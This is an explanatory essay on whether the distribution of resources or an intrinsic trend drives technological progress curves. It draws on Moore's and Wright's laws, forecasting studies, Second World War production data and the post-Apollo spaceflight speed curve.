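# What drives the curves of technological progress: the distribution of resources or an underlying growth in capability

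## The two views, and why a plot against time cannot decide between them

Many technologies become cheaper or better by a roughly constant percentage each year for decades. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that one watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, and puts the average fall since 1980 at about 10% a year. A progress curve plots a technology's cost or performance against time. People usually draw it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a constant yearly percentage change makes a straight line. The most famous progress curve tracks the number of transistors on a computer chip, which Gordon Moore of Intel expected to double every two years.

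Smooth improvement is common but far from universal. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years with no long-term trend, and electricity from new American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive in the decades after the first ones opened.

There are two competing explanations for why some technologies improve so steadily, and at such different rates. One is resources, meaning the money, people, equipment and computing power that go into improving or producing a technology. The other is a growth in capability that belongs to the technology itself. If resources drive improvement, a government that wants cheap solar power should buy panels and pay for research, but if panels are getting cheaper anyway, it can wait and save the money.

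### The resource view and the underlying-trend view

The resource view makes two claims. The first is that progress curves appear only where someone supplies resources, and that the slope of a curve reflects how much they supply. The second is that governments, firms and investors divide resources unevenly and for reasons of their own, such as war, prestige or expected profit. Together, they imply that whoever allocates the resources decides what advances and when.

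The second step matters more than it seems to. If investors sent money to whichever technology was already improving fastest, resources and progress would still go together everywhere, but the investors would be responding to the technology's promise, and their choices would determine little.

The underlying-trend view comes in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the slope is fixed for each technology, and extra effort does not change it. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, describes this as a standard assumption in economic models, where scientific and technological forces set the rate and direction of change, and prices, taxes and incentives have no effect on it.

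In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) come close to defending the strong form. They write performance as Q(t) = Q0·exp(k(t − t0)), where k is a constant that differs from one technology to the next. They estimated k from patent citations for 1,757 technologies, and the results range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for one branch of network software. They call the pattern "fundamental over the long-term and independent of 'effort' variables". Their main evidence is an earlier study by Magee and others, which found that performance kept rising exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not.

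That is evidence, but it is weak. Patent counts correlate with research spending, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that they also move with changes in patent law that have little to do with research. The time term in Singh and colleagues' formula also stands in for causes that cost money, since they grant that it absorbs the effects of science, borrowing from other technologies and growing production.

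In the weak form, the technology determines the order in which improvements become possible, and spending changes only how fast people move through that order. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer a mechanism that fits this reading. Inventors combine existing ideas into new working ones, so the stock of ideas grows roughly in proportion to its size, which makes the growth exponential. Science adds new basic ideas, which keeps inventors from running out of combinations. Engineers then try to build the ideas into products, and at this stage technologies improve at different rates for two reasons. First, where the components of a product interact strongly, changing one part upsets others and many ideas fail. Designers can split a chip that processes information into nearly independent modules, but machines that carry power have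 parts that must match one another, and they produce waste heat that must be removed. Second, technologies differ in how much performance they gain when a dimension shrinks or grows.

The weak form and the resource view both hold that a technology makes no progress without money, but they differ on how much progress money can buy. If component interactions and scaling set the slope, a very large budget for nuclear plants would not have made their costs fall as those of solar panels did. On the resource view, it might have. Innovation researchers had a similar debate earlier, between "demand-pull" and "technology-push". According to Basnet and Magee, the economist Giovanni Dosi settled it in 1982 by giving both sides equal weight. That debate was mostly about the direction of invention, while the current one is also about its speed.

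### Three meanings of "distribution"

The claim that the distribution of resources drives progress is ambiguous, because people can divide a total along three different lines.

They can divide it among technologies, as when a government funds reactors and neglects solar cells. The resource view is mainly about this kind of division.

They can divide it among projects within one technology, choosing between a single large programme and a hundred small ones. Erdil and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time, since researchers duplicate work and get in each other's way. This favours many small projects. But some projects yield nothing below a minimum size, and spreading a fixed budget thinly across those can waste all of it.

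Finally, they can divide it among firms or countries. A progress curve usually doesn't show this division at all. Singh and colleagues define the long-run trend by record-breaking performance, whoever achieves it, so the curve can keep rising while most firms and countries fall further behind the record.

A finding about one kind of division of resources is weak evidence about the others. For example, a technology's curve may depend heavily on whether anyone does the work but very little on which country does it.

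### Moore's law, Wright's law and Sahal's identity

Two formulas give the dispute a mathematical form. In its general form, Moore's law makes cost depend on time alone:

c = c0·exp(−mt)

Here c0 is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the yearly rate of decline. Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936, tied cost to experience instead:

c = c0·X^(−w)

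X is cumulative production, the number of units ever made, divided by the total at the start, so X = 1 when t = 0. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). With w = 0.32 that factor is 0.80, so the cost falls by 20% per doubling. This 20% is the traditional figure for manufacturing, although Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, suspect that it depends a good deal on which examples early writers picked. In their data w ranges from 0.07 for wind turbines to more than 2.5 for milk and cars.

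*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) contrasts Moore's law with Wright's law. Under Moore's law, progress is "inexorable" because the formula depends only on time. In Wright's law, cumulative production is a proxy for the effort people have put in. Moore's law therefore expresses the strong underlying-trend view in a single equation. Wright's law is a rough version of the resource view, since it counts units produced but omits laboratory research.

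In 1979 the engineer Devendra Sahal noticed that the two laws can be the same curve. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, so that X = exp(gt). Put this into Wright's law:

c = c0·(exp(gt))^(−w) = c0·exp(−wgt)

The result is Moore's law with m = wg. This identity holds closely for solar modules. Lafond and colleagues estimated w at 0.38 and the growth rate of cumulative production, g, at about 0.32 a year, which implies that prices decline at a yearly rate of 0.1209. They measured a rate of 0.1213 directly from prices.

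Suppose Wright's law has an exponent of w = 0.32 and cumulative production grows at g = 0.25 a year, compounded continuously. The matching rate of cost decline in Moore's law is m = 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08 a year. After ten years, Moore's law gives a cost of exp(−0.8) = 0.45 of the original, a fall of 55%. Cumulative production has by then grown to exp(2.5) = 12.2 times its starting level, so Wright's law gives a cost of 12.2^(−0.32), which is also 0.45 of the original. Because the two laws predict the same costs throughout the decade, the data could not show which law had produced them.

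Now suppose that yearly production stops growing at the start of the decade and stays level. If yearly output q has always grown at rate g until then, the sum of all past output is q/g, which here is four years' worth at the current pace. Ten more years of level output raise the total from 4 to 14 years' worth, so X = 14/4 = 3.5, and the cost falls to 3.5^(−0.32) = 0.67 of the original. Wright's law therefore gives a fall of about 33%, while Moore's law still gives 55%. Under Wright's law, the yearly rate of decline also slows from 8% at the start of the decade to 2.3% at the end, so the line on the logarithmic plot bends.

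The same arithmetic covers other cases:

| Yearly production over the next ten years | Cumulative production at the end (start = 1) | Fall in cost, Wright's law | Fall in cost, Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 0.25 a year | 12.2 | 55% | 55% |
| Speeds up to 0.50 a year | 74.7 | 75% | 55% |
| Stays level | 3.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Ceases | 1.0 | 0% | 55% |

### The forecasting contests

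Several teams have tried to settle the question by using hindcasting to compare how well the laws predict. They pick a past year, fit each law only to earlier data, forecast the years that followed and compare the forecasts with what happened.

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting cost on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources, with records of 10 to 39 years. They dropped one formula, a combination of Moore's and Wright's laws, because it fitted the past well but predicted badly. Wright's law made the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. The team measured error as the gap between the logarithms of forecast and actual cost. The square root of that gap grew by about 2.5% for each further year ahead, with little difference between formulas. The error depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the formula. Wright's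 and Moore's laws nearly tied because of Sahal's identity, since cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

Farmer and Lafond tested only Moore's law, in an improved version. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's value plus a constant and a random shock. Shocks in this model never fade, so an unlucky year shifts the whole later path. The expected squared forecast error is proportional to T + T²/n, where T is the number of years ahead and n is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. With n = 5, the sum is 1.2 one year ahead and 30 ten years ahead. In 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years, errors grew with the horizon as this formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice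 as large as in the simplest version of the model because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

Those forecasts covered 53 of the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond had collected. They removed the other 13, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, because the costs of these technologies showed no statistically significant improvement. That is reasonable for a study of how well trends persist, but the result therefore gives no evidence about why some technologies have no downward trend at all, which is the subject of the first step of the resource view.

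Lafond and colleagues then tested both laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though the researchers supplied it with the actual future production figures. An earlier test by Stephan Alberth had found it vastly superior, but the newer and larger comparisons do not support that. Lafond and colleagues also explained why cumulative production tracks time so closely. Adding up a fluctuating series smooths it. If yearly production grows at rate g with random fluctuations, the variance of growth in the cumulative total is only about tanh(g/2) times the variance of growth in production. For g = 0.25 that factor is 0.12, so the swings shrink to roughly a third of their size. Because a boom or slump in sales barely shows in cumulative production, the input to Wright's law looks like a time trend, and the law can hardly forecast better than one.

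The choice of data can also affect which view fits better. *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) reports a finding by Magee and others that Moore's law better describes records from many designs and factories, whereas experience curves may suit a single design in a single factory.

A near tie also does not mean that either law is right. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which forecasts from experts and from both laws tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Trends can also reverse. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls. Both laws would have missed this reversal, because time passed and builders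 gained experience throughout.

### Nordhaus's objection

Better statistics on the same data will probably not help, for a reason Nordhaus worked out. More production may lower cost, but lower cost certainly raises sales, and therefore production, so a plot of cost against cumulative production mixes the two effects.

His model has few parts. Let b be the true effect of experience, the w that Wright's law is trying to capture. Let h be the yearly fall in cost from every other source. Cost then falls at the rate

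p = h + bg

Output grows because incomes and population grow, at a rate z, and because falling prices attract buyers. With ε as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage gain in sales for each 1% fall in price,

g = z + εp

An analyst who fits Wright's law to the data will measure the ratio p/g. Solving the two equations gives

p/g = (h + bz)/(z + εh)

Suppose experience has no effect on costs (b = 0), costs fall 1% a year for outside reasons (h = 0.01), sales would grow 4% a year at constant cost (z = 0.04), and each 1% fall in cost raises sales by 1% (ε = 1). Sales then grow 5% a year, and the measured exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. This implies that every doubling of production cuts cost by 13%, when the true figure is zero. If b is instead 0.25 and the other values stay the same, the measured exponent is 0.4.

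Nordhaus also showed the problem in American data. For business productivity between 1948 and 2007, a model with experience alone gave an exponent of 0.278. When he added a time trend, the exponent rose to 2.149, which is not believable. Across 34 industries, the estimates with and without a time trend were almost uncorrelated, with a coefficient of 0.009.

This does not support the underlying-trend view, because Nordhaus's h contains everything except learning from production, including paid research and economies of scale. He was criticizing energy models in which inflated learning rates justify early spending on expensive technologies. Lafond and colleagues accept his basic point. They write that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal link is not, even though policy depends on it. If more production does lower costs, a government can push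 them down by ordering more.

### Effort in the equation: the research production function

Since Wright's law leaves out research, economists often use an equation that puts it in directly. A research production function gives the rate of improvement from the research effort supplied and the level already reached. The usual version comes from Charles Jones in 1995, and Erdil and colleagues write it as

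(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

A is the level of the technology, so the left side is its growth rate. I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly growth responds to research effort at a given moment, and β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as A rises.

This equation can express both views. If β and λ are both zero, the technology grows at the rate θ whatever anyone spends, which is the strong underlying-trend view. If β is zero and λ is one, constant effort gives a constant growth rate and doubling the effort doubles that rate, which is a simple version of the weak form. If both are above zero, growth slows unless effort keeps rising.

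The growth rate of A stays constant only if A^(−β)·I^λ does. If A grows at rate a and effort I at rate i, this requires λi = βa, or i = (β/λ)a. If β = λ = 1 and a technology starts out improving by 8% a year, effort must also grow by 8% a year to maintain that rate, and after ten years both will have reached 2.2 times their starting levels. If effort stays level instead, A gains the same absolute amount each year, so after ten years it has reached only 1.8 times its starting level and is growing at 4.4% a year. On a logarithmic plot, the curve flattens even though effort never fell.

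In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) classify the possibilities by how much the flow of improvements changes, in percent, when the level of the technology rises by 1% and effort stays fixed. This number equals 1 − β in Jones's equation. With fixed effort, the growth rate falls toward zero if the number is below one and rises if it is above one. Growth follows a straight line on a log scale only if the number is exactly one. They report that it is well below one for industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

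If those estimates are right, long straight progress curves are straight because the effort behind them was growing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) make this case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* for many industries, including the transistor record. They treat growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, and find that productivity fell while the number rose. This counts against the strong underlying-trend view, but much less against the weak form, because firms may have kept hiring researchers precisely because they expected steady progress.

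A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark for saying that ideas have become harder to find. In the example above, constant effort yields the same absolute gain every year, which looks like a decline only when measured in percentages.

The other caution is that measures of research effort often fail a minimum test. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any such measure should predict progress better than a model with λ = 0, in which effort has no influence, and they report that in practice many do not. These failures do not show that research is useless, because effort that grows smoothly is as hard to distinguish from the passage of time as cumulative production is. It is also often unclear whose effort to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent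 bulbs and LEDs had all affected it and they saw no way to add up the research behind them.

### What would tell the views apart

Nagy and colleagues say their database lacks enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially. Nordhaus's feedback loop means that the change in resources must also not be a response to the technology's progress, or cause and effect again cannot be separated. An event that meets this condition is a natural experiment, and three kinds are useful here.

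One test is a surge in spending, such as the American military orders of the Second World War. If the strong underlying-trend view is right, the slope stays the same. On the other accounts it steepens, and the amount of steepening shows how much the extra money speeds up progress. The resource view also predicts that a large enough surge will start a curve where there was none. The weak underlying-trend view allows this only if the technology was ready.

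A halt in funding is the harshest test of the strong form, under which progress should continue anyway. If the curve goes flat, the strong form is wrong for that technology, but the resource view and the weak form both remain possible. What happens when funding returns can help distinguish between them. If a new programme resumes at the level where the old one stopped, and meets the same obstacles in the same order, its progress looks like movement along a fixed path.

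When resources are divided unequally, researchers can compare groups at the same date, so the passage of time can't explain the differences between them. Suppose one laboratory has ten times the equipment of another. If the poorer laboratory reaches each level of capability a few months later, the extra equipment provides little more than a head start. If the gap keeps widening, or if some results never appear outside the richer laboratory, the equipment matters more than that. But the poorer laboratory can read the richer one's papers and copy its products, so a short lag may show only how easily knowledge spreads.

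## American military production in the Second World War

American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the country's factories made roughly two thirds of all the equipment that the two sides produced in the war. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use this surge as a natural experiment. It avoids Nordhaus's objection because the armed forces ordered tanks when they needed them, whether or not tanks had become cheaper. According to an official review in 1943, "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The twelve official criteria for placing contracts in 1940 had included price, but by March 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the production effort, had only three. In order of importance, these were speed of delivery, keeping the best factories free for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed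 the least new machinery.

Price still had some influence on orders. When two types of plane could do the same job, the cheaper one may have won the order, and a firm that performed well could hope for more contracts.

The war also weakened the correlation between cumulative production and time, because orders climbed steeply, levelled off in 1943 and 1944, and fell in 1945. The correlation still ranges from 0.59 to 0.86 in the three datasets that Lafond and colleagues assembled, but earlier figures from the chemical industry are all above 0.9.

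Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Monthly output then dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 and only partly recovered. By June 1945 Ford had built 3,773. Over the same period, the labour needed for one car fell more or less continuously, from roughly 1,200 hours to roughly 600. The hours kept falling even when output dropped in 1944, whereas they should have risen if a high rate of output had been keeping them down. This points to something that accumulates, either Ford's experience of building the car or changes that came with time.

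Not every factory followed this pattern. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle, which found that productivity stopped improving once Boeing scaled production down. Single cases like these are weak evidence, so the team collected as many as it could find.

### The data and the model

The largest monthly dataset gives labour hours per unit for 152 products, often by plant. It covers 124 series from aircraft plants, five types of ship, and 23 products from Ford's archive, mostly vehicles and engines. For total costs, the team used a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. It lists an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products, from bombers to clothing. The team matched these costs to monthly output. The last dataset contains ten monthly indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches.

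The model combines Wright's law with a time trend:

c = c0·X^(−b)·exp(−ht)

As before, X is cumulative production, b the effect of experience and h everything else, but t now counts months. Comparing each month with the one before gives Nordhaus's first equation again:

p = h + bg

Here p is the monthly fall in cost and g is the monthly growth of cumulative production, both measured in logarithms. During the war g varied a great deal and depended mostly on the fighting, so the team could fit a straight line to p against g, with slope b and intercept h. For labour hours they found b = 0.217 and h = 0.022. This line implies that hours fell by 2.2 + 0.217 × 20 = 6.5% in a month when cumulative production grew by 20%, and by 3.3% in a month when it grew by 5%.

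The strong underlying-trend view requires b to be zero, while Wright's law on its own requires h to be zero. The main estimates support neither:

| Records | Average fall in cost per month | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Fall per month from the time trend | Time trend's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
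| Contract prices, 7 series | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

The three shares average about half. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time both mattered "in roughly similar proportions". Adding the current month's output to the model made almost no difference.

Labour hours probably fell so much faster than the other two measures because most of the labour-hour series come from the aircraft industry, which was improving rapidly. New machinery may also have saved labour without saving as much money.

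The price regression has only seven series because Lafond and colleagues left out the overall totals and the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods. The prices it paid rose during the war. Wright's law implies very little progress for these goods even with huge orders, so the rise is weak evidence against the resource view. Lafond and colleagues assume that American firms had already made about as much clothing before the war as they made for the forces during it. The war therefore only doubled their experience, which would lower costs by about 4%, less than one year of wartime inflation. By contrast, American factories had made 799 tanks in the First World War and made 86,333 in the Second, so cumulative production grew 109-fold. With the same b of 0.055, experience alone would cut the cost of a tank by 23%. If the law holds, an order of a given size lowers costs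 far more for a product with little previous production than for one with a lot, so a buyer who spreads money evenly across both will see very uneven progress.

### How firm is the half-and-half split?

The evidence that experience mattered is fairly solid for labour hours. Adding a time trend lowered the estimate of b only from 0.253 to 0.217, whereas Nordhaus's estimate for American business became absurd when he added one.

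The exact split between experience and time is much less certain. When the team replaced the current month's cumulative production with the previous month's, the effect of experience on labour hours halved and the fall attributed to time rose to 3.6% a month, more than half of the total fall. In another version of the model, in which errors persist from month to month, hours per unit would have risen slightly over time without experience. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when the team allowed each branch its own time trend, though the margin of error was wide.

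The estimates also depend on guesses about how much firms had produced before the war. For aircraft, the team had counts of 62,401 planes built before 1940 and 296,429 built during the war, but for many products it had much less data. Lafond and colleagues judge that no plausible change to these guesses would raise the time trend's share above about 70%.

A more serious challenge is that procurement officers had good reason to give orders to the plants that could deliver, even if military strategy determined the total demand for bombers. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, finds clear signs of this in the records of wartime aircraft factories. Production lines with more cumulative output than others had already been more productive during the preceding twelve months. Fitting a simple learning curve to those lines would therefore mean attributing this earlier advantage to experience.

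Ilzetzki used only the changes in demand that came from military strategy. After Pearl Harbor the military wanted bombers, and later it wanted transport planes for the island campaigns in the Pacific and the invasion of Italy. Ilzetzki predicted demand for each production line from the output of all the other lines in the country that made the same broad type of aircraft, so a line that got more orders only because it was unusually efficient doesn't distort the result. An extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The method compares lines at the same date, so progress common to the whole industry can't explain differences between them.

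The gains were larger in plants that were running close to capacity. A plant with idle machines could meet new orders by running more shifts, while a full one had to find better methods. Managers at the busy plants sent more work to outside suppliers and did more to reduce absences and quitting, and they were probably quicker to adopt production lines too. So practice alone doesn't explain why workers became faster, and the same order could produce more or less progress depending on how close the plant was to capacity.

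The two studies make the strong form of the underlying-trend view very hard to defend for wartime manufacturing. The weak form is still defensible, because the wartime evidence mostly concerns how cheaply firms could make things that engineers already knew how to design. Boeing's B-17 bomber, for example, had an essentially fixed design after the first 134 of the 6,981 planes built. Military orders made such products cheaper, but this is little evidence of whether orders could have sped up the development of a plane that nobody yet knew how to build.

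### What the time trend may contain

The time trend in the table is a residual that includes whatever lowered costs across many products without following each product's own cumulative output. A good deal of that probably cost money, so the table does not show that half of the progress was due to resources and half to an underlying trend.

Some of the apparent effect of time may be learning that passed from one plant to another. Boeing designed the B-17, but Douglas built 3,666 of them at Long Beach and Lockheed built 2,750 at Burbank. The labour data record experience separately for each plant, starting from zero. If Boeing's engineers showed Douglas how to save a thousand hours per plane, the saving would appear in the Douglas figures as an effect of time, although Boeing had learned the method by filling military orders.

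The aircraft industry as a whole also moved during the war from nearly handmade planes to standardized products with interchangeable parts, according to Ilzetzki. Because many plants made this change within the same few years, it would look like a common trend. At their peak, aircraft deliveries were about 3.5 times their January 1942 level, while labour hours and factory floor space had grown about 2.5-fold, so each unit of labour and space yielded about 40% more planes.

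Federal research spending grew very quickly during the war, but Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly figures for individual products. Because research rose along with both time and production, leaving it out may make the effects of both look larger than they were. The team doubts that this omission explains the results, because military research was often meant to produce better weapons rather than cheaper ones.

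Finally, some of the trend may be general technical change that would have happened without the war, such as better tools and materials from other industries. Of the four, only this one fits the underlying-trend view well.

Lafond and colleagues tried to detect learning across products by adding total war production to the model. The results were inconsistent between datasets and rarely significant. This is weak evidence against such learning, because total war production is a very crude measure of what one bomber plant learned from another.

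The size of the trend also suggests that the war was responsible for it. A fall of 2.2% a month compounds to about 23% a year, more than twice the average rate for solar panels since 1980, and labour hours in aircraft factories are unlikely to have fallen that fast without the war. The 0.4% a month in the other two datasets comes to about 5% a year, which could plausibly be a peacetime trend. Checking this would require the same products' costs before 1940 and after 1945, but the study's cost records begin and end with the war.

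### The Liberty ships

The effect of experience also needs closer examination, and the best-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built during the war. Lafond and colleagues used records that list 2,458 of these ships between December 1941 and December 1944. The labour needed per ship fell steeply, and in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed this to learning by workers and organizations. For decades, economists treated the yards as a standard example of people getting better at a job by doing it.

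Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records in the National Archives to add data on equipment investment and ship quality that earlier researchers had lacked. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to the equipment data. Lafond and colleagues interpret this as evidence that labour productivity improved mostly because the capital stock grew, and that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning. Thompson's own summary is more cautious and doesn't give a single figure for the size of the correction.

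An earlier draft, Thompson (1997), examines Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme. Output per worker there rose as equipment per worker increased and as ship quality fell. Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

The equipment finding weakens the case for learning by doing much more than it weakens the resource view. Someone had to pay for the equipment, and the yards needed it because the government wanted ships quickly. But the finding does change how a government might lower costs. If practice lowers them, it has to order many ships and wait for the yards to improve, whereas if machinery does, it can pay for the machinery directly, and an order that leads to no investment may do little to lower costs. Data on cumulative production can't separate the two effects, because yards that built more ships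 also had more equipment.

The decline in quality is a worse problem for both views, because the part of the fall in hours that came from it was not progress. On a plot of labour hours per ship, a ship that took less time to build appears as an improvement even if it is more likely to crack. Lafond and colleagues think that changes in quality matter little in their data, since most factories were making fixed designs. But the Liberty ship also had a fixed design, and Thompson could detect the decline only by looking up what happened to the ships afterwards.

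## Aircraft speed and spaceflight: a curve that stopped after the Moon landings

Wartime orders mostly made existing designs cheaper. After the war, the American and Soviet governments paid for machines that nobody had built before, and the highest speed at which anyone had travelled rose more than tenfold between 1953 and 1969. Kevin Kelly tells a popular story about these years that supports the underlying-trend view in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, a post on his blog The Technium. In 1953, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest air vehicles since 1903. Extending the curve gave orbital speed within four years, and a flight to the Moon soon after if the country was willing to pay. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. Almost no expert had expected either event so early,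 and Kelly takes this as a sign that the trend may lie in the technology itself.

### How good is the evidence for the 1953 curve?

Kelly quotes the story from *The Spike*, by the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick. Broderick probably got it from the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, since Broderick (1996) told a mailing list that the book would cite Stine's predictions. *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine, 1961) says that officers drew the curve to persuade the Air Force to "get moving" on space flight, and that the curve reached orbital speed in late 1957.

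None of the three accounts cites a document from 1953, and Stine was writing more than three years after Sputnik. But he worked closely with a former chief of the Air Force office, so he may well have heard the story first-hand. The chart on Kelly's page also appears not to be the original. Its label, "Martino72-43", suggests that it came from a 1972 book by Joseph Martino, who had been a major at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The story is plausible, but these accounts are not enough to check which vehicles the officers plotted or how they extended the line.

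Both choices matter a great deal, as the speeds themselves show:

| Year | Vehicle | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Wright Flyer III | 60 |
| 1947 | Lockheed Shooting Star, a jet | 1,000 |
| 1953 | F-100 Super Sabre, a jet | 1,215 |
| 1957 | Sputnik, without a crew | 28,800 |
| 1969 | Apollo 10, returning from the Moon | 39,900 |
| 1976 | SR-71, the record for a crewed jet | 3,530 |

Aeroplanes became about 20 times as fast between 1905 and 1953, or 6.5% faster each year. A straight line on a logarithmic plot would have reached orbital speed, another 24 times higher, shortly after 2000, not in 1957. To get 1957, the officers must have either used a curve that bends upward even on a logarithmic scale, as Stine describes it, or included rockets. Germany's V-2 missile had already exceeded 5,000 km/h during the war, and orbital speed was only about five times higher.

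Stine followed the upward bend further and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". The fastest crew by then, Apollo 10's, had reached about 0.004% of the speed of light, and no crew went faster in the fifty years after that flight. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, called the trend curves "totally bogus" because they joined the histories of very different vehicles. The 1982 forecast came from the same curve as the 1957 one, so anyone who counts the 1957 forecast as evidence for an underlying trend has to count the 1982 forecast against it.

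### Money and the dates of Sputnik and Apollo

Kelly also writes that none of the technology for these journeys existed in 1953, which is too strong. In February 1947 the research organization RAND gave the Air Force a report on a satellite. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the report predicted that the first nation to succeed in space would gain great prestige. Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* describes a 1948 review that found a satellite feasible but not worth its cost, and the military put the idea off. According to an Air Force history declassified by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, a real space programme began in 1954 but had little money before 1956.

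By then Wernher von Braun, the country's most experienced rocket engineer, was ready to launch a satellite. Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* describes his 1954 plan to put clusters of small solid-fuel rockets on top of the Army's Redstone missile. The government instead chose Vanguard, a new rocket managed by the Navy. The United States could therefore probably have reached orbital speed before Sputnik did in 1957 if it had given satellites a higher priority, so the technology did not fix the date. This fits both the resource view and the weak form of the underlying-trend view.

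Kelly uses Arthur C. Clarke as an example of a visionary who was too cautious. In a passage that Arsov (2025) quotes, Clarke says that he overestimated the time and underestimated the cost, and that in the 1930s "no one could have believed that such sums would ever be available". His predicted date was therefore too late at least partly because he did not expect so much funding.

Those sums arrived after Sputnik. President Eisenhower had kept the programme modest, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Our Space Policy Evolved* recounts, and President Kennedy expanded it. NASA's budget rose about fifteenfold in six years:

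| Year | NASA budget (billions of dollars at the time) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| 1972 | 3.4 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.3 | 1.0% |

NASA's budget fell by about two thirds after inflation between 1966 and 1975, and in recent years its share of federal spending has been below half a percent. The decline began three years before the first landing, once NASA had paid for most of the development. The earlier surge in funding is a fairly good natural experiment in how resources affect progress, because it came from rivalry with the Soviet Union and not from a fall in the cost of rockets. It produced a landing on schedule, and the Moon flights ended as funding fell. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and for decades afterwards astronauts went no farther than low orbit, at about 28,000 km/h.

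Forecasts from the time complicate this a little. According to the introduction to Stine's article, *Look* magazine polled scientists at the start of 1958 and put a Moon trip in the last decade of the century. By January 1960 the magazine had moved its forecast to 1967 to 1969, which proved right, although Kennedy did not commit the country to a landing until 1961. Informed people could evidently see that a landing was within reach before anyone had agreed to pay for it, though they may also have expected the money to come.

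### Did physics end the curve?

The rival explanation is that higher speeds became too hard to reach, whatever anyone spent. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so going from the 1953 jet record to orbital speed takes about 560 times as much energy per kilogram. Rockets face a harsher rule, because they must also accelerate the fuel they have not yet burned. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the final speed v of a rocket that starts from rest is

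v = u·ln(M/m)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, M is the mass of the rocket at the start and m is its mass when the fuel is gone. To reach a speed v, the ratio M/m has to be exp(v/u). The best practical chemical fuels give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. To reach 8 km/s, roughly orbital speed, a rocket must start with about 6 times its final mass. For 16 km/s the ratio is 35, and for 32 km/s it is more than 1,200. Each doubling of speed squares the ratio, so a steady exponential rise in speed would soon need an impossibly large rocket.

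A better engine would help, but developing one depends on funding. In the 1960s the United States tested nuclear rocket engines with an exhaust speed of around 8 km/s, then cancelled the programme in 1973 as space budgets shrank. Such an engine would lower the mass ratio needed to reach 16 km/s from 35 to about 7. That might have allowed one more increase in speed, perhaps for a flight to Mars, but under the rocket equation the next increase would again have required an impractical ratio. Stine had noticed that each type of vehicle levels off at a practical limit, and that the overall curve keeps rising only when someone invents a new type.

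Crewed speed records also depend on where crews go. Anything that falls back to Earth from the Moon arrives at about 11 km/s, the speed of Apollo 10's record. A much higher record would require a more distant destination or a deliberately faster return, and after Apollo no government paid for either. NASA's uncrewed Parker Solar Probe passed the Sun at about 192 km/s in December 2024, but it got most of that speed by falling toward the Sun.

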